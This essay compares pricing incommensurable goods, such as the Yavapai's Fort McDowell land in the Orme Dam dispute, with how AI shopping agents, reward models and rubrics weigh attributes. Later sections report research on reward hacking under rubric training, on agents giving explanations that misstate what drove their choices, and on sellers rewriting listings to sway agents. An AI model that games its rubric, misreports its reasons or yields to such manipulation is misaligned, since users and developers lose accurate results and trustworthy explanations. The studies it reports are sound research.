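| Land for development in Phoenix | somewhat more | somewhat less |
| Fort McDowell | residents forced to move | residents stay |

The difference in flood levels was so small that the Army Corps of Engineers didn't map it. The study's measurements of floods and costs showed that the city could have almost everything it wanted without flooding the reservation, although the dam's supporters had for decades presented the conflict as a city's safety against a few hundred Indians.

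An advisory committee appointed by Arizona's governor then recommended New Waddell, saying that it would cost less and that choosing Orme would harm the Indians and probably lead to years in court. On November 6, 1981, Secretary of the Interior James Watt announced a plan that included New Waddell and left out Orme, according to the Bureau of Reclamation's *Reclamation and Arizona*. The government later raised the existing Roosevelt Dam by about 77 feet, which the Bureau says provided the extra storage that Orme would have supplied.

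Espeland herself thinks the Bureau would surely have built Orme if the law hadn't forced it to prepare alternatives. The political scientist McCool, in another review of *The Struggle for Water*, partly credits "number-crunching bureaucrats" with stopping the dam. On this evidence, formal analysis did more for the Yavapai than the decades of informal judgement before it.

Politics mattered as well. In September 1981 nearly 100 Yavapai, about a quarter of the community, walked 32 miles to the state capitol in temperatures of up to 110 degrees Fahrenheit. They called it the second Trail of Tears, after the march of 1875, and so brought back into the debate a history that the scoring had left out. Environmentalists opposed the dam because it threatened Arizona's few nesting bald eagles. The Fountain Hills Times' *Watt stopped in Fountain Hills before Orme decision* reports that Watt expected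 a lawsuit if he chose Orme and a furious congressional delegation if he didn't. Nobody can say which of these pressures decided the outcome.

It is also unclear how much of the help came from commensuration. The law required the Bureau to describe the harm and compare alternatives, which it could have done without adding anything up. Ordinary units for money and floodwater clearly helped, but no comparable evidence shows that the price of the land or its weight in the social account did the Yavapai any good. *Bureaucratizing Democracy, Democratizing Bureaucracy*, a 2000 article, similarly reports that the Bureau's models brought more groups into its decisions but strictly controlled how those groups could express what they valued.

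### Whether a price changes the thing priced

Many Yavapai thought the government misunderstood the land by putting any price on it, however high. A Yavapai teenager compared selling the land to selling your mother. Espeland explains this objection using constitutive incommensurability, Raz's idea that refusing to trade some goods is part of having them.

Raz notes that friendship and marriage depend on shared understandings of how friends and spouses treat each other. One of these is that a friend isn't for sale. On this view, a man who would give up a friend for the right sum was never capable of friendship, rather than merely valuing it little. A price therefore can't be a neutral measure of friendship, because anyone who sincerely accepted it would already lack the friendship being priced.

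The understandings can be quite specific. Many people who would be insulted by Raz's offer of money to leave their spouse for a month will take a better-paid job that keeps them away from home for as long. The Yavapai likewise would not give up the land for money but were willing to earn money from it, and they ran a sand and gravel business on the reservation and later a profitable casino.

Espeland found that pricing the land, or at least the long fight over the dam, changed what the land meant to the Yavapai, but in the opposite way from what Raz's argument might lead us to fear. Having to explain for years why Fort McDowell was different from other land made them more attached to it and better at describing the attachment. Dobbin adds that they seemed to regard their bond with the land as partly their own construction. The effect of pricing is hard to separate from that of the threatened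 eviction, which would probably have made them value their home more even if nobody had mentioned money.

The case can't test the other half of Raz's claim, that people who accept a price lose the good, because the Yavapai never accepted one. Even if the government had taken their land and they had accepted the money, the money would have been compensation for a loss rather than payment for a willing sale.

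Raz also holds that friendship and money are incomparable, which is a stronger claim than that they have no common unit. Ruth Chang has replied that when people call a friendship incomparable with money, they often mean that it is far more valuable. Hood's words support her. He said the land was worth billions, but to the Indians it was worth more than that. He ranked the land above the money without pricing it, so a person can refuse to sell something and still compare it with the buyer's offer.

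### Anderson's argument about ways of valuing

In *Value in Ethics and Economics* (1993), the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson reaches a similar conclusion without relying on incomparability.

1. People value things in different ways. They love their children, respect strangers, admire paintings and use tools, and these attitudes differ in kind as well as in strength.
2. Each attitude comes with its own standards of behaviour. Someone who respects a stranger, for example, won't manipulate her, even for her own good.
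3. An action is rational when it adequately expresses the attitudes that people and things deserve. Good results are not enough.
4. Buying and selling something treats it as an object of use, which anything else of equal price could replace.
5. Some goods deserve a different attitude.
6. So treating those goods as commodities fails to value them properly, however high the price.

Espeland (2002), in *Lessons learned from a small native American community*, concludes that how people express a value can matter as much as how highly they rate it. This explains why doubling the offer to the Yavapai would not have answered their complaint.

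Critics are most likely to reject the third premise. Many philosophers would deny that one policy can be worse than another merely because of the attitude it expresses, if both leave everyone equally well off. Anderson can reply that people often make such judgements in ordinary life. For example, a widow who receives a cash payment instead of a condolence letter may reasonably feel slighted, even if she needed the money.

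The fourth premise has a different problem, because listing a dollar value for something in a table isn't the same as selling it. The value of a statistical life, for example, isn't an offer to buy anyone's life. The pricing of Fort McDowell was much closer to a real purchase, since the law required the government to offer the market value and allowed it to take the land. Anderson's argument is therefore stronger against the Orme Dam than against the pricing of small risks.

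### Taboo trade-offs

Psychologists have tested how people react when someone weighs a sacred good against money. Philip Tetlock calls this a taboo trade-off, and a choice between two sacred goods a tragic trade-off. In *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (2000), he and his colleagues had people read about a hospital administrator who could save Johnny, a five-year-old who needed a new liver.

In the taboo version, the transplant would cost $1 million that the hospital could otherwise spend on better equipment and salaries to attract good doctors. In the tragic version, there was only one liver, and an equally sick six-year-old needed it too. The researchers also varied whether the administrator decided quickly or after long thought, and which option he chose, which made eight versions.

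People thought better of the administrator if he agonised over a choice between two children, but worse of him if he agonised over a choice between a child and $1 million, even if he saved the child in the end. So they objected to the weighing itself as well as to the wrong choice, much as the Yavapai objected to the valuation before anyone had made a formal offer.

The experiment doesn't show that people were right to object. Better equipment and better doctors would presumably save other patients, so the taboo choice may have been a tragic one, between the life of a named child and the lives of children who weren't identified. Tetlock has also argued that officials can avoid outrage by describing a taboo trade-off as a tragic one, or by being vague about it. If so, the taboo may affect how officials talk about trade-offs more than which ones they make.

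A Swiss survey comes closer to what happened in Arizona. For *The Cost of Price Incentives* (1997), the economists Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee asked people in a community that might have to host a nuclear waste store whether they would accept it, and 50.8% said yes. When the interviewers added that every resident would receive money each year, only 24.6% accepted. They then offered more to those who had refused, and just one person changed their mind.

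The higher offer gave no sign that these people were holding out for more money. Many had apparently been willing to accept the site as a civic duty, but saw it as a bad deal once payment was offered. This is better evidence for the alteration claim than anything in the Orme case, but it comes from a survey about a hypothetical payment, and an offer of money can also make people suspect that a site is dangerous.

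### Does every refusal have a hidden price?

The main objection to Raz, Anderson and the Yavapai is that people who refuse to name a price only hide it, which extends Sunstein's point about pollution limits to every choice. If a government spares a valley by rejecting a dam with net benefits of $100 million, it has acted as though the valley were worth at least that much. The objector says it would be better to write the figure down and see whether it is sensible. Gregory, writing about environmental risk, likewise blames many failed local and national policies on a reluctance to face unavoidable trade-offs.

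The objection is strongest when officials make the same kind of choice many times. Suppose one road safety programme prevents a death for every $2 million it spends, and another prevents a death for every $20 million. Moving $20 million from the second to the first prevents ten deaths instead of one. Officials who thought it indecent to compare lives with money might never notice this, and nine more people would die as a result.

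But an implied price can reflect the circumstances of a choice rather than the chooser's values. Suppose a woman misses a $200 flight to sit with a friend in hospital. An observer could say that she values the friendship at $200 or more. If the airline had charged $20, she would have done the same thing, and the observer would have written down $20. Her choice shows that she ranked one option above the other in that situation, but not that she first converted both into a common unit.

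We can test whether a common unit might be at work by checking whether the price that explains one choice also predicts the next, as it should if a price guides the choices. The Yavapai's refusal of $33 million sets a minimum for their price, the refusal they would have given to $66 million raises it, and Hood's roomful of cash raises it again. Some sum might eventually have persuaded them, but until someone finds it, "we won't sell" explains everything the hidden price does, and more simply.

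We can infer even less about the land's value from the government's choice, because the New Waddell plan was $18 million cheaper than Orme. Officials gave up almost nothing, apart from some development land in Phoenix, to leave the Yavapai where they were. The two plans came out nearly equal before anyone counted the Yavapai's land, though the case is often told as a victory of sacred land over calculation.

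If the alternative had cost $200 million more than Orme, sparing the reservation would have cost about $570,000 for each of its 350 residents. If there had been no alternative, some people in Phoenix might have lost their homes in floods. The reply about common units wouldn't have prevented those losses, and officials would still have had to decide whether they were bearable. They could have done so without putting a price on the land, perhaps by asking whether any flood damage could justify breaking the promise of 1903 and forcing the Yavapai out again. But to decide responsibly, they would have needed to know how much damage to expect.

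## AI agents that shop and book for people

The Bureau of Reclamation spent three years comparing its plans, and the Yavapai could object to the results. An AI agent can compare eight brands of toothpaste and buy one while its user is doing something else. In both cases, anything people care about can affect the choice only if the comparison includes it.

### What the agent receives

Shopping agents run on large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots. Some use the same web pages as people. In the experiments in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (Cherep, Ma and colleagues, 2025), the agent received the code for whatever part of a shop's page was in view. It could click, scroll, type and go back until it put something in the cart.

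Other agents receive a product list that software has already put into a standard form. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, a poster by Besbes, Kanoria and colleagues, prints part of such a list. Two of its eight products appear here, with shortened titles.

| Field | Product 1 | Product 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Title | Boka fluoride-free toothpaste, for sensitive teeth | Colgate Optic White, removes tea stains |
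| Price | $35.97 | $12.96 |
| Rating | 4.5 | 4.7 |
| Number of reviews | 44,311 | 47,933 |
| Sponsored | yes | no |
| Overall pick | no | yes |
| Scarcity tag | no | no |

Every field in the list except the title is a number or a yes-or-no answer. The list gives the number of reviews but not their text, so an agent with only this list can't learn that a toothpaste tastes of chalk.

Companies are now standardising how agents get such information. *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (Guo, Xu and Zhang, 2026) describes Google's Universal Commerce Protocol, a common standard for AI systems, merchants and payment companies. Amazon's Shop Direct lists more than 100 million products from over 400,000 outside merchants, and a feature called Buy for Me can order any of tens of millions of these products for a customer.

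A language model receives the user's request and the product information, then produces text that names a product, often after writing out its reasoning. It doesn't have to apply a formula. Nobody directly sets how much weight it gives each attribute, so researchers have to infer the weights from many choices.

The institutional cases suggest five predictions about such agents.

1. A good that is missing from the listing will get no weight, like the fodder and medicine in the Prussian forests.
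2. Small gaps between numbers will get too much weight, as they did with people who fixated on whichever attribute was numeric.
3. Sellers will change whatever the agents read, as law schools did with their median test scores.
4. Offers will become more alike, because every seller will be trying to satisfy the same comparison.
5. Users will come to want what agents compare, which would be value capture.

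Experiments have tested the third prediction directly and the first two in part. The fourth and fifth are untested.

### A mock shop with random prices

The fullest experiment is in the paper behind the poster, by Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), also called *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*. They built a mock online shop and randomly varied each product's position, price, rating, number of reviews and tags. Three models, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, then made thousands of choices. The researchers described these choices with a standard economic model, which gives each product a value

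V = position + tags − b·ln(price) + c·rating + d·ln(reviews) + appeal

where "appeal" stands for everything else about the product. The chance that the agent chooses product i out of n is

exp(Vi) / (exp(V1) + ... + exp(Vn))

The first formula is a weighted sum like the one in the daughter's table. The logarithms mean that a 10% price cut counts equally for cheap and expensive products. The second formula allows for an agent choosing differently when it sees the same products again.

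The next table shows what would happen to a product that an agent chose 10% of the time. The first row follows from the fitted values of b, and the researchers report the other rows.

| Change to the product | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price 10% lower | 11.6% | 11.6% | 12.3% |
| Rating 0.1 points higher | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
| "Overall Pick" tag | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
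| "Sponsored" tag | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |

All three models favoured cheaper, better-rated and more widely reviewed products, as a sensible shopper would, but the weight they gave to ratings over price looks odd. An extra 0.1 points on the rating offset a price rise of about a quarter for Gemini, a third for Claude and two thirds for GPT-4.1. At GPT-4.1's rate, a toothpaste rated 4.6 would be worth $20 if one rated 4.5 cost $12, and few people would pay that much more.

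A product's position on the page also affected the models' choices, although position doesn't indicate quality unless the shop ranks by quality. Claude chose one product 4.5% of the time when it was at the bottom right of the page, and about five times as often when it was near the middle of the top row. The effect persisted when the researchers replaced the page with a text-only list, where Claude and GPT-4.1 favoured the first product and Gemini favoured the third. Telling the models to ignore position didn't reduce the effect much.

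The same paper reports a result that seems to contradict the second prediction. In simple tests with one clearly best product, the models often missed a 0.1-point advantage in rating. If models give small gaps too much weight, they should have noticed this one every time.

The fitted formula suggests how both findings can be true. Suppose eight products are identical and equally well placed, except that one has a rating 0.1 points higher. The formula gives that product a 19% to 25% chance of being chosen, depending on the model, compared with 12.5% for a random pick. Even a large price change has a limited effect on the choice, so an agent can accept a much higher price for a trivial difference in ratings. But the effect of that difference is too small to outweigh the randomness in the choice, so the agent can also overlook it when nothing else separates the products.

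Another possible cause is that language models are worse at comparing numbers that are close together. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1 was right more than 92% of the time when comparing numbers in different notations, but made most of its mistakes when the numbers were close.

These models are now old, and Allouah and colleagues found that newer ones did better on the tests with a clear best choice, but position effects have persisted. In *Seeing Like a Shopper*, Kim, Baek and Lee (2026) showed GPT-6 Luna, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Qwen3.8-Flash pictures of shop shelves with a letter on each product. By moving the products and letters separately, they found that the models favoured products at the top of the picture and products labelled A. The label A raised a product's odds of being chosen by a factor of up to 8.8.

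In one test, Kim and colleagues painted the products grey, and Qwen3.8-Flash still chose the first letter 45.3% of the time, compared with 9.0% under an even spread. This bias does no harm when the model has nothing else to go on, but it matters more when real products are close in value. The researchers estimated the bias and removed most of it, which lowered the first letter's share to 13.9%. The models' preferences among the products held steady when the view changed.

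### One attribute at a time

A weighted sum assumes that the agent considers every attribute at once. Cherep and colleagues found that many models behave more as if they check one attribute and move on to the next only if the products tie on the first. They gave 17 models 50 pairs of similar products, whose ratings differed by no more than 10 points out of 100 and whose prices differed by no more than half. Thirty people chose between the same pairs. The table shows the increase in a product's chance of being chosen, in percentage points.

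| Chooser | If it had the higher rating | If it was cheaper | If it was cheaper and the ratings were equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 61.8 | 24.5 | 75.5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 64.7 | 30.2 | 93.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 46.7 | 32.5 | 20.4 |
| People | 5.0 | 9.4 | not tested |

GPT-5 and Llama mostly bought the higher-rated product, or the cheaper one when the ratings were equal. In a separate test with a wider range of gaps, larger differences in price or rating didn't produce much larger effects, so these models seem to respond more to which number is better than to how much better it is. This is good evidence for the second prediction. If a daughter's agent worked this way, it could choose a home for her father that was an hour away over a nearby one because their ratings were 4.7 and 4.6.

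The human figures are a weaker baseline than they seem. People who make 50 choices for a small payment, and take nothing home, may not read ratings closely, and the effects of ratings and price on their choices were small enough to be due to chance. But real purchases suggest a similarly small effect. Cherep and colleagues cite a field experiment at the furniture retailer Wayfair, where an extra half star raised sales by about 5%. They also cite evidence that customer ratings often have little to do with objective measures of quality, so it is hard to defend following them as closely as the agents do.

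### Numbers against words

No published experiment appears to have tested directly whether AI agents share people's bias towards attributes shown as numbers. Researchers could easily test this by showing an agent two hotels, with prices in dollars and quality in words, then swapping the formats to see whether its choices change.

The closest study suggests the opposite. In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026) had 12 models choose between a standard and a premium version of everyday products such as jam and kitchen knives. The models were given the price as a number but the quality only as a written description. To measure how much quality affected the choices, the researchers had another AI model score the descriptions from 0 to 100.

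In the ten models where this could be measured, doubling the premium version's price relative to the standard version's reduced its share of choices by 15 percentage points on average. Doubling its relative quality score raised that share by 44 points. Quality therefore affected these models' choices even though it was described in words, and if anything they seemed to respond more strongly to the descriptions than to the price.

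Doubling a quality score isn't equivalent to doubling a price, which weakens this comparison. A knife whose description scores 80 may be much better than one whose description scores 40. Sun and colleagues also never presented quality as a number, so we can't tell whether it would have counted for even more if they had.

Research on AI models as graders gives some evidence that they may favor numbers. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) lists "concreteness" among their known biases, meaning a preference for answers with specific details, including numerical values and technical terms. But a model that favors numbers when grading an essay won't necessarily prefer a hotel whose rating is a number. The explanation for the human bias toward numbers, that people find it tiring to turn "almost certain" into 95%, also may not apply to language models.

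### What an agent can read

If a formula for rating care homes doesn't include company at lunch, letters from grateful families won't change a home's score. An agent that reads those letters could learn that the staff eat with the residents, and take that into account without anyone first turning it into a number. So the first prediction applies fully to an agent that has only a product list, but much less to one that can read reviews or ask its user questions.

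Agents look for qualities other than price and ratings when users tell them what matters. In *The Behavioral Fabric of LLM-Powered GUI Agents* (2026), agents told to value tradition looked for family-owned or long-established businesses, and those told to value sustainability looked for eco-friendly options. Without such instructions, agents defaulted to low prices and high ratings. The shoes they bought cost $44.26 on average, compared with $50.09 for all the suitable shoes on offer.

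In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, Claude models got these instructions by interviewing volunteers about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how they wanted their agents to negotiate. Each volunteer then got an agent with its own instructions, and the agents traded with each other. An interview like this can bring in a good that no listing mentions, provided the person knows about it and thinks to bring it up, and the daughter knew about lunch only because she had visited at midday.

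An agent can also take a person's request into account and still fail to pick the right product. *Can LLMs Give Good Product Advice?* (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 pairs of products along with a person's request, and the model picked the product that the study treated as correct 44.7% of the time. This fell to 13.3% when the request was replaced with somebody else's. With no request, the model always said it had too little information to choose.

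A formula would have ranked the products the same way in all three cases. But the 31-point fall exaggerates how well the model understood people's needs, because the substituted requests were often for a different type of product, and the model then rejected both options. When it had the real request and chose a product, it chose correctly 63.2% of the time, only modestly better than chance.

Telling an agent about one preference can also make it neglect other attributes. Cherep and colleagues told some agents that "The user is on a tight budget" and others that the user valued experts' recommendations. The agents then followed price or the experts' recommendation so closely that they mostly disregarded the other attributes. A daughter who tells her agent that company matters might therefore get a home with cheerful lunches but too few nurses, even though her table, which left out company,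 had covered staffing well.

An agent reads everything it is given, so details the user never meant to matter can also change how it weighs attributes. Sun and colleagues described some purchases as a small treat and others as ordinary, and on average the models chose the premium product more than three times as often when it was a treat, which may be what the user wanted. But the models also chose it 36% more often when the user was paying with a gift card than from a checking account, although the user would keep any unspent balance in both cases. The effects were no smaller in the more advanced models, which included GPT 5.4.

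### What a harbour view is worth

If nobody has set the weights an agent gives to different attributes, a user may want to know what they are. Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, estimated these weights for hotel rooms. They took the attributes from an earlier study of guests at a hotel in Hong Kong: the view, the floor, access to a club, the minibar, a free smartphone, the cancellation terms and the price. They combined these into 480 possible rooms, paired the rooms at random to make 240 choices, and told each model to decide for a user who relied on it completely.

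They then fitted a model much like the one for the mock shop. An attribute's value in money is its weight divided by the weight of a dollar:

willingness to pay = −(weight of the attribute) / (weight of price)

Suppose a harbour view adds 0.6 to a room's value and each extra HK$100 a night subtracts 0.15. The view is then worth HK$400 a night, because paying that much more would subtract the same 0.6.

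The larger models, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 3.1 Pro, gave usable valuations, which were generally higher than those of the human guests. We would expect lower valuations if the agents chose on price alone. The valuations rose when the researchers described the user as a business traveller whose company was paying, or showed the model expensive past choices, and fell when they described the user as a student on a tight budget.

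Smaller models did not make sensible trade-offs. Some always chose the first room whatever its attributes, and some seemed to prefer higher prices. A model that always picks the first room has no measurable willingness to pay, because nothing in the listing affects its choice.

The human figures come from guests at a single hotel, so we can't use them to predict what a particular user would pay. A higher value may be right for someone on honeymoon but wasteful for someone arriving at midnight and leaving at six. All the attributes were in the listing, so the study can't show how a model would treat something the hotel hadn't mentioned, such as thin walls.

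When a user asks an agent why it chose a room, the answer is only partly reliable. Freedman and Toni's *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) had several models choose between options with four attributes, each rated low, medium or high, and name the attribute that had mattered most. In one setting the options were drugs, described by their efficacy, safety, durability and how easily patients could keep taking them.

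The researchers estimated each attribute's weight from earlier choices and multiplied it by the difference between the two options on that attribute. If efficacy had a weight of 1 and safety a weight of 0.8, a drug one level better on efficacy but two levels worse on safety would gain 1 and lose 1.6. The model should then choose the other drug, with safety as its reason.

This method predicted 80.4% of new choices, but the attribute the model named matched the calculated one only 61.0% of the time. That match rate ranged from 37% for GPT-5-nano choosing software to 85% for GPT-5-mini choosing policies. Some mismatches may be errors in the method, which mispredicted about a fifth of the choices. When the researchers replaced durability with an irrelevant attribute, the symmetry of the packaging, the models named it as their reason less than 1% of the time. Still, an agent that says it chose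 a home because of its nurses may have chosen it because of its price.

A user who doesn't trust these reasons could ask for a shortlist and make the final choice herself. Guo and colleagues show in a theoretical model that this can backfire even if the assistant ranks every product correctly. They assume that people overweight whichever attribute stands out. Suppose a shopper used to choose between an excellent coffee machine and a poor one, and bought the excellent one. Her assistant now shows her the two best for her, the excellent machine and a good one. These differ less in quality, so the price difference stands out, and she may buy the good machine even though the excellent one would suit her better and now costs less than it did. An agent that chose for her would avoid this mistake, but only if it knew what she valued, as Guo and colleagues assume.

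### What sellers do about it

Guo and colleagues report that retailers are already changing their websites to appear more often in AI recommendations. *E-GEO* (2025), an early study of such techniques, includes instructions for rewriting product descriptions so that language models will rank them higher. One of these instructions is to change the style and grammar but not the facts.

Allouah and colleagues measured how much rewriting a product's description affects shopping agents' choices. They picked a product at random and gave its details and its competitors' sales to a second AI model, which rewrote the description without inventing any features. The shopping agents then faced the same 200 choices again, with only that description changed.

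The product's share of purchases rose by an average of 2.7 percentage points with Claude, 4.8 with Gemini and 5.6 with GPT-4.1. Three quarters of the cases showed no clear change, but some of the other changes were large, such as a 21.8-point gain for a mousepad. These results support the third prediction, but they don't fit the view that only numbers count, because the sellers gained by changing words.

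Whether this harms buyers depends on what the new words say. Adding that a lamp can be dimmed helps anyone who wants a dimmable lamp. Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, separated information from wording more cleanly. They showed models such as GPT-4o two products with matching prices and ratings, added a sentence to one, and raised that product's price until the model chose it only half the time. The price difference at that point measures how much the sentence was worth.

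For six of the sentences, agents chose the product whose listing included the sentence at least 95% of the time when prices were equal, so the six seemed equally effective. But the premium agents would pay for them ranged from 1.6% to 21.4% of the price, or $1.60 to $21.40 on a $100 pair of headphones. One of the largest premiums went to a product that "9 out of 10 buyers keep" when its rival's listing said that 1 out of 10 buyers return it. Both sentences state the same fact, so a buyer whose agent pays more for the first gets nothing for the extra money.

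The platform that runs the shop may matter more than the sellers. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (Affonso, 2026) simulates a market in which six sellers and a platform learn by trial and error how to profit from an AI agent's biases. It measures the results by consumer surplus, the quality of the product bought minus its price.

| Who adapts to the agent | Change in consumer surplus |
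|---|---|
| Sellers only | +9.6% |
| Platform only | −27.0% |
| Both | −37.1% |

In the simulation, when the platform ranked products by quality, persuasive descriptions helped buyers because better sellers had higher profit margins and could spend more on them. When the platform learned to sell the top positions, worse sellers could pay to appear first to the agent. However, the agent was a formula with biases based on earlier experiments, and the higher margins of better sellers were assumed. If worse products had the higher margins, persuasive descriptions might hurt buyers even on a platform that ranked by quality.

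### The untested predictions

Offers would converge only if sellers changed what they sell as well as how they describe it. The existing evidence covers what agents buy, and no experiment has followed sellers long enough to see whether they respond this way.

Allouah and colleagues found that agents often concentrated their purchases on a few products and never chose some of the others. Many agents may also share tastes, because nearly all of those in the *2025 AI Agent Index* run on GPT, Claude or Gemini models. Different models can agree even when there is no right answer. In Blumer, Kumar and colleagues' *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (2026), five models from four developers all preferred larger numbers to smaller ones, and names popular among babies born in 2020 to less popular ones. If millions of purchases depended on tastes like these,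 sellers would have a strong reason to cater to them.

But the models' preferences may be too unstable for a hotel to rebuild its rooms around them. Blumer and colleagues found that small changes in the wording of a question could alter these preferences, and Allouah and colleagues found that a model update could drastically change which products sold.

Giving agents personal information may also keep purchases varied. Kim and colleagues gave their models descriptions of real households and compared the simulated purchases with the real ones. The models reproduced differences between groups, such as richer and poorer households, about twice as well as a statistical model trained on 383 other households. The match was still loose, with correlations of 0.25 and 0.30, but the result suggests that agents with some knowledge of their users won't all buy the same things. An agent that captures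 group differences could still serve the typical young family well while missing what is unusual about a particular one.

There is even less evidence for the prediction about users' wants. The closest comes from two experiments in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), in which 2,012 people chose an eBook from a real catalogue. According to a summary in *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026), people were much more likely to choose a sponsored book when a chatbot actively promoted it than when it appeared on a traditional search page. The researchers had picked the sponsored books at random, so the chatbot wasn't simply recommending better ones.

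The participants could also trade their book for a dollar, and this measure showed no significant drop in how much the chatbot's customers valued their choice. The conversation may have made them want the book, or the dollar offer may have been too crude a test to reveal any regret. Choosing one book after one conversation is far from value capture. To test for that, researchers could randomly give half of a large group a shopping agent for a year, then ask everyone to describe a good hotel. If the prediction is right, the people with agents would talk more about prices and ratings, and less about whatever they used to like.

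## Scoring an AI system's answers with a single number

Developers shape how a language model makes trade-offs by scoring its answers during training, although nobody directly sets how much weight a shopping agent should give to ratings. A common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback. As *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it, people compare pairs of answers to the same request and say which is better. Developers use these comparisons to train a reward model, a second model that gives each answer a number. They then adjust the language model so that its answers earn higher numbers, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original version.

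Reward models usually rely on the Bradley-Terry formula, which gives the chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

Here rA and rB are the two answers' scores. This is the mock shop formula with only two products. Suppose the daughter asks a chatbot which care home to choose. Answer A compares fees and nursing hours and recommends Beechfield. Answer B asks whether her father is lonely. If 70 out of 100 people prefer A, its score under the formula is ln(70/30), or 0.85, higher than B's, and training makes answers like A more common.

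Each person who compared the answers decided which attributes mattered and combined them into one verdict, and the formula then combined the verdicts. The resulting 0.85 reflects how many people preferred A, but doesn't measure how much better they thought it was. An answer without a spelling mistake gets a lead of 4.6 if 99 out of 100 people prefer it, while an answer that warns about a dangerous drug interaction gets a lead of only 0.41 if 40 people miss the danger and the other 60 prefer it. An even split produces a tie, whether everyone was indifferent or half hated one answer and half hated the other.

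Sometimes no set of scores fits what people prefer. Suppose one person ranks three answers A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. To match these majorities, A would have to score above B, B above C, and C above A, which is impossible. Dong (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, shows that a more detailed reward model doesn't solve this problem. Such a model can tell more answers apart, which reduces one kind of error but also exposes more comparisons that no single score can fit consistently.

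### Judges who agree on everything but the winner

Developers often use language models as judges too. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) investigated why judges disagree. They had 21 models pick the better answer in each of 50,013 pairs from public datasets. Separately, they asked each model which answer had more of each of 87 attributes, such as clarity, warmth and factual accuracy. Seven people then judged 23 hand-picked pairs, including 21 on which the models had disagreed.

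One of these pairs responded to a request to complete a rhyme about dancing. GPT-4 produced a couplet, with disclaimers before and after it about not knowing the original. Gemini produced only "Off with your shoes, Dance till you lose!" All seven people agreed that GPT-4's answer was more qualified (hedged) and that Gemini's was more direct, but two preferred GPT-4's answer overall and five preferred Gemini's.

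In a weighted sum, GPT-4's lead would be

(weight of caution × its extra caution) − (weight of directness × Gemini's extra directness)

The seven people agreed about who had more of each attribute, but their agreement doesn't determine how much weight to give either one. Someone who just wanted a rhyme could even give caution a negative weight.

The wider results look similar. The table shows how often two judges agreed.

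| Judges and pairs | On the better answer | On the attributes |
|---|---|---|
| 21 models, all pairs | 74.0% | 88.2% |
| 21 models, 11,524 disputed pairs | 49.8% | 84.3% |
| 7 people, 21 disputed pairs | 57.6% | 92.8% |

Cao and colleagues also estimated the weights behind each model's choices. Each model's weights were stable, but they differed between models. Gemma-3-27B, for example, gave more weight to empathy than to correctness. When the researchers kept the attribute judgments unchanged and fitted new weights to the verdicts in each dataset, the models' average agreement with those verdicts rose from 66.5% to 72.0%. But longer answers tended to win in one dataset and lose in another, so someone still has to decide whose weights to use.

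The table makes the agreement on attributes look stronger than it is. Cao and colleagues counted a comparison only if both judges gave a definite answer that stayed the same when the two responses swapped places, which ruled out roughly three quarters of the models' comparisons. When they also counted "no clear difference" as an answer and allowed for chance, the models agreed slightly less about attributes than about winners. Agreement was also weaker on some important attributes, such as factual accuracy, on which models that chose different winners agreed only 64% of the time.

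Different weights are a likely explanation for the 2–5 split, but not the only one. The people compared only two or three attributes per pair, and said which answer had more of each without saying how much more. Some of them may have found GPT-4's hedging slight while others found it unbearable, or they may have disagreed about which couplet was better.

### Training on a checklist

A developer who doesn't want judges to supply their own criteria can write a rubric, a list of what a good answer to a particular request should contain. According to *Eat Your Precision* (2026), some systems add up the scores for the individual criteria, while others have a language model combine them. Rubrics are useful for training on tasks such as medical advice, where there is no simple way to check whether an answer is right.

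*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) directly tested whether ungraded qualities decline when models are trained on rubrics. Leading AI models compared the trained models with the originals. They preferred the trained models when they used the rubric, but preferred the originals when they judged overall quality without it. This happened in all four main runs. The training had rewarded completeness more directly than it penalised wordiness, factual errors and irrelevance. Using a stronger model to apply the rubric during training cut the loss of quality in medicine by more than half, but didn't eliminate it.

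The omitted-attribute theorem broadly predicts this. But wordiness is easy to count, so leaving it out of a rubric, like leaving tuition out of the law school formula, is an oversight or a choice. Factual errors are harder to cover because nobody can list in advance every false thing a model might add, but a grader can check what the model wrote. *Eat Your Precision* describes a system for writing clinical notes whose reward also depended on whether the conversation with the patient supported each claim in the note.

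Training on a rubric may still do more good than harm if it stops early enough. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports that on unfamiliar tasks, quality first rose and then fell as training continued, as true value did in the ten-hour example. It proposes scoring a random selection of the criteria at each step, so that the model doesn't keep training on the same list. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) addresses the weighted sum instead, by grouping criteria into dimensions that must all be satisfied together. *RubricArmor* (2026) tries to repair the rubric before training starts.

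Language models judged overall quality in these tests, and they too give some qualities more weight than others. They may have marked down long answers more than a worried patient would. The tests are good evidence that training on a rubric changes qualities the rubric doesn't grade, and somewhat weaker evidence that people would find the answers worse.

### What one number can't represent

Even a complete rubric ends in a score, and a score cannot represent the lawyer and the clarinettist as the small-improvement argument describes them, neither better than the other nor equal. In *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, Kangyu Wang (2025) applies this to AI, arguing that maximising a single reward presupposes completeness, which means that for any two options, either one is better or they are equal.

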